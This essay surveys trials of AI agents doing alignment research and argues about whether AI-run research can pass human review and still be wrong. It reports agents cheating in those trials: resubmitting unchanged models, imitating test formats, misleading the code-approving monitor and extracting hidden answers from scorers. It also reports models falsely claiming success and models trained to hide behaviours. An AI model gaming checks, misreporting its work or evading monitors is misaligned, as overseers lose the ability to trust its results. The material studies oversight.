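If an auditor who recognises every error checks about 300 outputs and finds no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of outputs contain one. For an auditor who recognises half the errors, the limit is 2%, and they would have to check about 600 outputs without finding an error to lower it to 1%. An auditor who recognises no errors will always report a clean audit, so their audit provides no information about the error rate.

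The team can plant errors to help establish which row of the table applies. Suppose it adds 20 errors to the sample and the auditor finds 10. The best estimate of d is 50%, but with so few planted errors the true value could plausibly be as low as 30%. Using 30% gives an upper limit of about 3.3%. Because chance could skew both the audit and the estimate of d, the team can have only about 90% confidence in that limit.

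The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, which may not be true for AI agents. If an agent writes one faulty scoring program and uses it for every experiment in March, a clean audit of February's work won't reveal the problem. An auditor who has just read 200 correct outputs may also read the 201st less carefully than the first, so d can fall during the audit.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones, and people can plant only the errors they know about. A team can invent a reference or reverse the sign in an equation, but it can't plant a mistake that everyone in the field makes. An auditor might find all 20 planted errors and still recognise none of those shared mistakes, so the team would calculate a limit of about 1% when the audit hadn't established one.

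### From cockpits and clinics to research

The findings about attention probably apply to alignment research. Researchers who supervise agents have other work to do, and the agents are right often enough that checking them can feel like a waste of time. The findings about expertise probably do too, since radiologists with years of training followed wrong suggestions on images they were qualified to read.

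Researchers have some advantages over pilots because they rarely have to respond within seconds, can repeat an experiment, and can choose when to check. Setting aside an hour only to review an agent's work would be closer to the condition in which the flight-simulator participants detected failures very efficiently. If a researcher watches the agent while writing a paper, the situation is closer to the one in which participants missed failures.

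Mistakes take longer to show up in research than in flying or medicine. A pilot who overlooks a malfunction will often find out during the flight, and a doctor may see a patient fail to recover. An agent's research mistake may go unnoticed until another team fails to replicate the result a year later, or may never be found. Until then, researchers would not see the mistakes that cause algorithm aversion, so their complacency could last much longer than a pilot's.

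Errors in research can also be harder to recognise than the failures in the flight simulator. Full attention was enough to notice most of those failures, but it may not be enough for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Protected time and fewer interruptions should help people catch a bug or an invented reference, but may not help them much in catching a flawed argument about what an experiment implies.

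## Which alignment research have AI agents already done?

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments with little human help. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a trial in which these agents proposed 1,601 training methods to address ten faults in language models. People couldn't have followed that much work closely, so the team relied on automatic tests and AI monitors to identify which methods worked. In other trials, agents searched for ways to train a strong model with a weak one, audited models for hidden behaviours, and tried to explain how models work internally.

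### How the agents worked

Each fault had its own group of agents. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 began by surveying the literature, and described each method they found in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web, and chooses a method from a few candidates.
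2. It writes a short paper that explains the method and why it might work. The system locks the paper before training starts, so the agent can't revise its reasoning to fit the result.
3. A monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data, or training data written by Claude or another larger model. A second monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
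4. The approved program trains a small language model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tests the trained model and returns the scores.
6. The agent posts the scores and the code to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents share, and starts again.

Without the rule about training data, Claude could have written thousands of well-behaved answers for the smaller model to imitate. The trial would then have tested Claude's behaviour rather than its research.

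The agents' best method against deception was to train the target model, Gemma-2-2B, to correct false statements in its prompt. Before the training, the model named Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly, but agreed with a document that claimed it was Sydney. The agents trained it on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. It had to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one, because training on false statements alone might have taught it to contradict everything in its prompt.

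### Scoring a method

A method's overall score on n tests was the geometric mean of its closed fractions, the shares of the possible improvement it achieved on each test:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The table compares this with the ordinary (arithmetic) mean for two invented methods.

| Closed fractions on three tests | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
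| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first method has the higher arithmetic mean even though it barely helps on the third test, but the second has the higher geometric mean because it helps on all three. An agent therefore gains little from a method that only fits the quirks of one or two tests.

A method also had to leave the model's other abilities largely intact. The scoring program tested general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following. It disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's. This check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise alone would rarely lower all ten scores, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following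 instructions.

### Results on the ten faults

The target models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each fault had a held-out benchmark that differed from the tests the agents worked on.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback from the user |
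| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Another kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in its data | A model that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | Unseen text-adventure games |
| Deception | States a known falsehood under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
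| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it shouldn't | A different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap on the tests the agents were working on. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains persisted when the team applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

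In the behavioural audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and talked with the model for one, three or five turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied. Chen and colleagues examined two faults more closely, using three-turn conversations. A judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

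| Fault | Untrained model | Method from the middle of the leaderboard | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

By these ratings, the winning method closed (8.7 − 2.1) / (8.7 − 1) = 86% of the gap for prompt injection, but only (7.5 − 5.7) / (7.5 − 1) = 28% for deception. On the tests, the deception method had closed 82%. The two deception figures measure different things, since a model can answer most questions honestly and still get a poor rating for one lie in a conversation. But anyone who saw only the 82% would probably expect a more honest model than the one in the audit.

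For both faults, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. The winners' higher scores may not have meant much better behaviour outside the tests. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per fault, so they leave the question open.

In another experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best method closed 65% of the gap in an audit covering ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used only about 2,400 training examples.

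This experiment comes closest to what AI companies hope a model will do, which is help align its successor. However, the agent had spent 60 hours improving its result on this same audit, and Anthropic's own training has to cover more than these ten faults.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and for all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

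Anthropic's headline result for deception is that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is an average over the researchers' ideas, but the 85% is an average over the winning methods of several runs. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human idea between 60% and 70%. The two methods were very similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as in a neutral context.

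Unlike the human researchers, the agents also had the advantage of seeing their scores and trying again. If an idea failed to improve even one of the tests, it scored zero, and a human author had no chance to find out why and fix it. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without failing the check on the model's other abilities.

The agents' winning score is also biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150. Suppose 150 methods all have a true score of 50, and random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest measured score would average about 63, even though no method is better than the others. The highest of six such scores would average only about 56.

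For these reasons, Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same computing power and feedback for the same two days.

In 30 runs, the team also had agents start by faithfully implementing a researcher's idea, then improve on it or move on to something else. These agents did about as well as agents in 30 runs without a human idea. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Their methods were more varied at first, but most of that variety disappeared after about 20 attempts.

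The agents may still have needed human ideas. All of them had read a survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by people, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy built on one published technique. So one more idea from someone who had read much the same literature may have added little.

### Cheating

After each run, a monitor read the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every case the monitor flagged. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more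 than one category.

None of the 39 became a winning method, though one reached the top three on its leaderboard through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. A future model could cheat more often and still have a lower measured rate if its reasoning didn't reveal the attempts.

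### Weak models supervising strong ones

An earlier trial gave the team good reason to expect cheating. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. A model with half a billion parameters stood in for the people, and one with 4 billion stood in for the more capable AI. The smaller model labelled training examples, with many mistakes, and the agents had to train the larger model on those labels so that it did better than the smaller one. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

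The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Here the best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy were 80%, a student with 70% accuracy would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The hourly figure includes the cost of computing power for training, which Chen and colleagues' $4 an hour does not.

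The gains carried over only partly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the PGR of two of the agents' best methods on maths and coding tasks that the agents hadn't worked on. One scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding, because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker on coding tasks.

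The gains didn't carry over when the team adapted one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and its production training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, below the record of 0.97. The team tried only this method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, and suspects that a better attempt might succeed. The result still doesn't fit well with the August trial, in which every method worked on a larger model. But the larger models in that trial were at most 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the agents had to improve several tests at once instead of one.

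The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified these entries. Submission limits helped only when they were extremely strict, because otherwise the agents used their submissions more carefully.

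In this trial, agents made faster progress and scored higher when the researchers gave each one its own vague starting point, such as reweighting the data, than when they all started from the same place. Agents that shared a starting point soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Detailed guidance made agents do worse, whether it was a fixed workflow they had to follow or a large set of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance.

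For this trial, people built the datasets and chose a problem with a clear measure of success, which Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation". Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, leaves out this work when it calls proposing research directions the only meaningful role a person played. That role shrank in August, when agents that chose their own directions did as well as those starting from a human idea.

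### Audits for hidden behaviours

Agents have also looked for faults in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of the audits. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the agent had the most useful tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

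Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, so current agents would probably do better. But real audits would be harder, because a company with a new model would have no known answer to check the agent's ten guesses against, whereas the researchers had planted the behaviours themselves. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model. How easily the agent found a behaviour also depended on how the researchers had planted it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but much less often with models that had learned it from example conversations.

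Audits also require judgement at many points. Bowkis and colleagues write that automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour require judgements about which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, and how to interpret what the model did.

### Explaining how models work

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents search 131,072 features of the model Gemma-2-9B for the one that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features that experts had selected.

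| Measure | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the concept and not to similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Makes the model express the concept when amplified | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were good at finding a feature that was active in the right texts, but much worse at finding one that changed what the model wrote. An effect on the model's writing is stronger evidence that the feature matters. Tan and colleagues found that the agents designed useful comparisons but often misread the results, which is a reason for caution about delegating the analysis stage.

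In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain what individual components of a model do, and compared its explanations with experts' published ones for six tasks. The agent seemed to do about as well as the experts. However, the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others without relying on experiments. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. One study had described a component as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new examples it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Whether an agent agrees with an expert is therefore only weak evidence of whether its explanation is right.

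Tools for inspecting a model's internals haven't clearly made agents better at this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the problem of making these tools useful to agents as open. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, the most successful agents used tools that relied only on the model's outputs.

### Proofs

Mathematics has the most reliable way of checking an agent's work, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI agent tested this way solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Even this low success rate is useful, because the computer rejects the failed proofs and nobody has to read them.

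Some alignment research also consists of theorems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove guarantees for a procedure in which one AI, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, looks for flaws. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the papers on a topic are sound and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, and his chance of exposing a false one is at least

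(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

After ten independent attempts, the chance that Bob has missed every false statement is at most (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, being wrong about one of them could change the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

This wasn't a trial of AI agents, but if an agent proved such a theorem in Lean, a computer could check the proof. It would still take experiments and human judgement to find out whether real arguments break down into parts the way the theorem requires, and whether a person can judge those parts correctly.

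### Choosing and building the tests

In most of these trials, researchers could check the agents' work because someone had supplied a good standard to check it against. Chen and colleagues put a lot of manual work into theirs. For each benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 of the model's responses to check that the answer key was correct and that the questions provoked the fault itself, not just confusion about the task. They also chose target models that had room to improve.

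The choice of tests strongly affected what the agents found. In one experiment, a group of agents worked on prompt injection with a single test instead of several. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but only 2.0% on a second test and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Experiments with three jailbreak tests had a similar result. Each group improved the score on its own test, but on average the gains hardly carried over to the tests it hadn't seen.

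The rules people set also affected which model won. In a week-long run, 12 agents tried to reduce ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. People had anticipated that a model could look safer by refusing more requests, so they added a rule against refusing harmless ones. The system rejected 73 of the 340 models that the agents trained and scored, 69 of them at least partly for breaking this rule. The highest-scoring model, with an overall score of 48.0, was rejected because it refused too many reasonable requests. The best model that followed the rules scored 21.6.

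Chen, Wen and Kirchner also became more careful in describing what the tests do. In the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they refer instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, and they limit the result to "well-characterized" faults in the title. The later wording is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks and AI models graded many of the answers.

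Agents might eventually take over building benchmarks too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents over ten rounds of revision. They then tested Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build the benchmarks, on the finished versions. A high score means the benchmark was too easy to reveal much.

| Benchmark | Human guidance | Opus 5's score |
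|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Does a paper's author answer a reviewer's criticism? | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Does a paper's author answer a reviewer's criticism? | Detailed instructions and sources | 65.9 |
| Can an AI avoid proposing ideas that have already failed? | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Can an AI avoid proposing ideas that have already failed? | Detailed instructions and sources | 84.4 |

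Detailed guidance made the benchmarks harder, and benchmarks built without guidance failed quality checks more often. AI reviewers found problems such as answers left in files that the test-taker could read, and programming bugs so well known that models had probably memorised the solutions. Only one run was done without guidance, and the agent also chose a different subject in that run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

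Some faults are hard to test for. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for days, testing each method will be slow and expensive. Other faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Chen's team suggests that agents could turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test, but people or AI systems would first have to notice the fault.

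## Can alignment research pass human review and still be wrong?

When AI agents searched for new training methods in August 2026, automatic tests showed which methods raised a score, but no test could show whether a finished model was safe to release. People have to judge safety from many scores and other evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-run research could make people confident in a wrong answer even if no agent was trying to mislead them. They don't cover deliberate sabotage by an AI researcher, which they treat as a separate problem. They also exclude cases where the agents find no way to align the next model, because people would then know the research had failed.

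### The argument step by step

Alignment research has to end in an overall safety assessment. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can't measure alignment directly, so they judge it through proxies such as honesty tests.
2. Deciding what the proxies imply about a model's behaviour after release is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. So is combining many results that depend on one another.
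3. An agent trained on people's flawed judgement of such tasks will make errors that match the flaws, and reviewers with the same flaws will miss them.
4. Other sciences correct such errors over time. In alignment, the first clear sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous model.
5. The agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time. Human approval can't train them to, because people approve of some wrong answers.

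Review can change the mix of errors in a body of research. As an invented example, suppose the research contains 90 errors of a familiar kind, such as bugs, and 10 misjudgements about what a test measures. Reviewers catch 95% of the familiar errors but only 10% of the misjudgements, and a second round of review catches the same shares of what is left.

| | Bugs | Misjudgements |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 90 | 10 |
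| After one review | 4.5 | 9 |
| After two reviews | 0.2 | 8.1 |

Two reviews remove more than 90% of the errors, so the research has improved. But almost all the remaining errors are misjudgements, and a third review by similar people would remove less than one of them on average.

Experts can agree on a wrong idea until later experiments and theories correct it, as happened in physics. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, though they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. That mistake lasted for decades without harming anyone, but a company that releases a misaligned model may not have decades to discover its error before someone is harmed.

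Models already make this kind of error. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The testers could recognise every claim of success as false because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows the right answer in advance when an agent claims to have shown that a model is safe.

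Someone could accept most of these steps and still be fairly optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects the path from current models to an automated alignment researcher to be continuous, so people can improve their safeguards along with the models. A mistaken assessment would then probably concern a model only slightly more capable than the last one, and people might notice the mistake while they could still fix it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about sudden changes. If a new model learned to influence its own training, for example, every earlier result that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at once. Neither side gives an error rate for safety assessments, so much of the disagreement is about how gradual progress will be.

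### Ten studies with a shared assumption

Step 2 includes a problem that can arise even when every study is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results favour safety by

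(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't tell a test from real use. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, whether or not the model is safe, and if it is false, every study comes out favourable regardless. The chances of ten favourable results are then

if the model is safe: 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414

if it is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

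The results now favour safety by only about 4 to 1. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the model was safe should end up about 81% confident. If they wrongly treated the studies as independent, they would end up 99.998% confident.

More studies of the same kind wouldn't help much. Even if they were perfect whenever the assumption held, any number of favourable results would support safety by at most 10 to 1, because there would still be a 10% chance that the results meant nothing. Testing the assumption would be more useful.

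| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Odds in favour of safety after ten favourable results |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 to 1 |
| 1% | 35 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 347 to 1 |
| 0% | 59,049 to 1 |

Nine favourable results and one unfavourable result would be much stronger evidence of safety than ten favourable ones, favouring safety by about 2,800 to 1. In this example, a false assumption never produces an unfavourable result, so a single one proves that the assumption holds. Real flaws are less clear-cut, but if a hundred studies of a model have all come out well, it's worth asking whether any could have come out badly.

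The example is easy because we know the shared assumption and how likely it is to be false. Bowkis and colleagues name three possible sources of unknown shared assumptions: agents that share weights and training data, reviewers who share biases, and methods that many studies share. A flawed test invented by an agent could affect every later study that tries to improve on it. Safety engineers can use a Bayesian belief network to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but they can map only the dependencies they have thought of. A company could also have an agent pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

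### Are AI's errors harder to spot than people's?

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot: agents learn to win approval, they make unfamiliar mistakes, their results are more closely linked, they produce more research, and people may be unable to follow their arguments. Other researchers have tested some of these reasons, though rarely on alignment research itself.

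Direct evidence supports the claim about approval. AI companies train models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged whether a model's output was correct, before and after this training.

| Task | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
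| Answering questions, reward designed for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answering questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models had become more convincing without becoming better at the tasks. In the worst case, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. These were models from 2024, and companies now also train on problems that a computer can mark. But a computer can't mark a conclusion about what an experiment implies, so the problem probably remains for that kind of work. Human scientists also learn to please referees, but they get far less practice, because a scientist might receive a few hundred reviews in a career and a model can learn from many thousands of ratings.

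The evidence on *unfamiliar mistakes* is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the tested model that it is being tested for scheming, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. In the trial of weak models supervising strong ones, agents did cheat in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. But *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a pilot study in which AI agents analysed the same data and reached different results, mostly because of choices that human researchers also make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting biases of three language models with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Across five subject areas, the models' biases resembled those people had shown before ChatGPT came out (r = 0.87), but the resemblance disappeared for later questions (r = −0.28).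 Five data points can't establish much either way.

It also isn't clear that we should hope for familiar mistakes. A reviewer may miss a familiar mistake because they would have made it themselves, just as they may miss an unfamiliar one because they don't think to look for it. If models have learned human biases from human writing, their errors could be the ones that step 3 is about.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

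There is much more evidence that different models' errors are linked. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives a panel of nine the weight of

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

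With the same average correlation, a thousand judges would count for about as much as 2.6 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models answering multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

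The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. This may be partly because good models fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which would also mislead people.

An obvious precaution is to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps by having pairs of models judge the same claims. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

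p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table applies these correlations to models with invented error rates.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
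|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Choosing a second model from a different family lowers the share of false claims that both models accept from 9.8% to 8.2%, but choosing more accurate models lowers it further. In the real data, the share was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). So a company shouldn't take much comfort from a second company's model agreeing with its own.

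None of this shows that AI systems' errors are more correlated than people's. Spiro compares the two for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro cites earlier research that puts the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. But Spiro didn't measure the human figure on the same questions, and high correlations are easy to get with this measure. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 50 points too low whenever the event happened and 50 points too high whenever it didn't.

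AI analysts also disagree with one another when the work leaves more room for choice. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared human and AI analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answer was yes in 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI ones. The AI conclusions formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were more evenly spread. Readers can tell from a spread like the human one that the data don't settle the question. If an alignment team ran an agent three times and got three answers from the same cluster, it would have no sign that the question was still open.

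### More research than people can read

A larger volume of research also makes errors harder to find. Agents that produce ten times as much research at the same error rate make ten times as many errors, and reviewers have less time for each paper. Reviewers may find it harder to see how the papers depend on one another, too.

Automating research can also help people find errors. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that AI makes it practical to analyse the same data in every defensible way and report how much the answers vary. But AI also makes it easy to run twenty analyses and report only the best. If the analyses were independent and each had a 5% chance of showing an improvement that wasn't there, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Running more analyses can therefore help or hurt, depending largely on whether people see all the results or a selection.

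Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication should expose lucky results and some bugs. It will do less to expose a mistaken assumption that every copy of the agent shares, for the reason the ten studies showed. AI peer review may not solve this either. In the pilot study in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, reviews by other agents didn't eliminate the differences between AI analysts. Where the analysts converged, they seemed to be imitating examples of good papers rather than responding to criticism.

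The concern that people won't be able to follow an AI's arguments is mainly about the future. Leike expects human alignment researchers to be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since it is in their own field. If so, the problem begins with more capable systems. Formal proofs would partly avoid it, but people would still have to decide whether a theorem describes the model they intend to release.

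### Human research has the same flaws

A defender of automation could accept nearly everything so far and reply that the same is true of ordinary science. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* lists studies in which independent human teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data and reached conflicting conclusions. In one, 73 teams studying immigration policy produced widely varying estimates. Human alignment researchers also share training, reading lists and favourite theories. If AI agents make fewer serious errors than people, a company that refuses their help will have a worse safety assessment.

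This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human research is safe by default, though Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that, and nobody has measured how often human alignment research is wrong. It is a weaker argument for releasing a model. A safety assessment has to be good enough for the decision that depends on it, and one as good as people would have produced may not be. If neither people nor AI can yet produce a trustworthy assessment of a model, it is sensible to delay its release.

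### Starting with what can be checked

Carlsmith's more constructive reply is to first automate the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He would then use large amounts of that research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it.

Many of these experiments would test ways of helping people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce them with the model's help. If one way of working with the model reliably led the physicists to the right answers, that would be a reason to use that method on questions without known answers. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether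 the same people catch them with AI help.

Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because most suspects couldn't invent one that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a colleague is trying to do good research only has to look for honest mistakes. Reviewers have less of this background knowledge about AI agents, so they need either stricter checks on the output or better evidence about how the agent works. Experiments on how models behave and what happens inside them could provide that evidence.

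He finds some comfort in AI companies needing to solve similar problems to automate biology or physics, and having strong commercial reasons to do so. But they may automate those sciences too late to help, and mistakes there usually do less harm.

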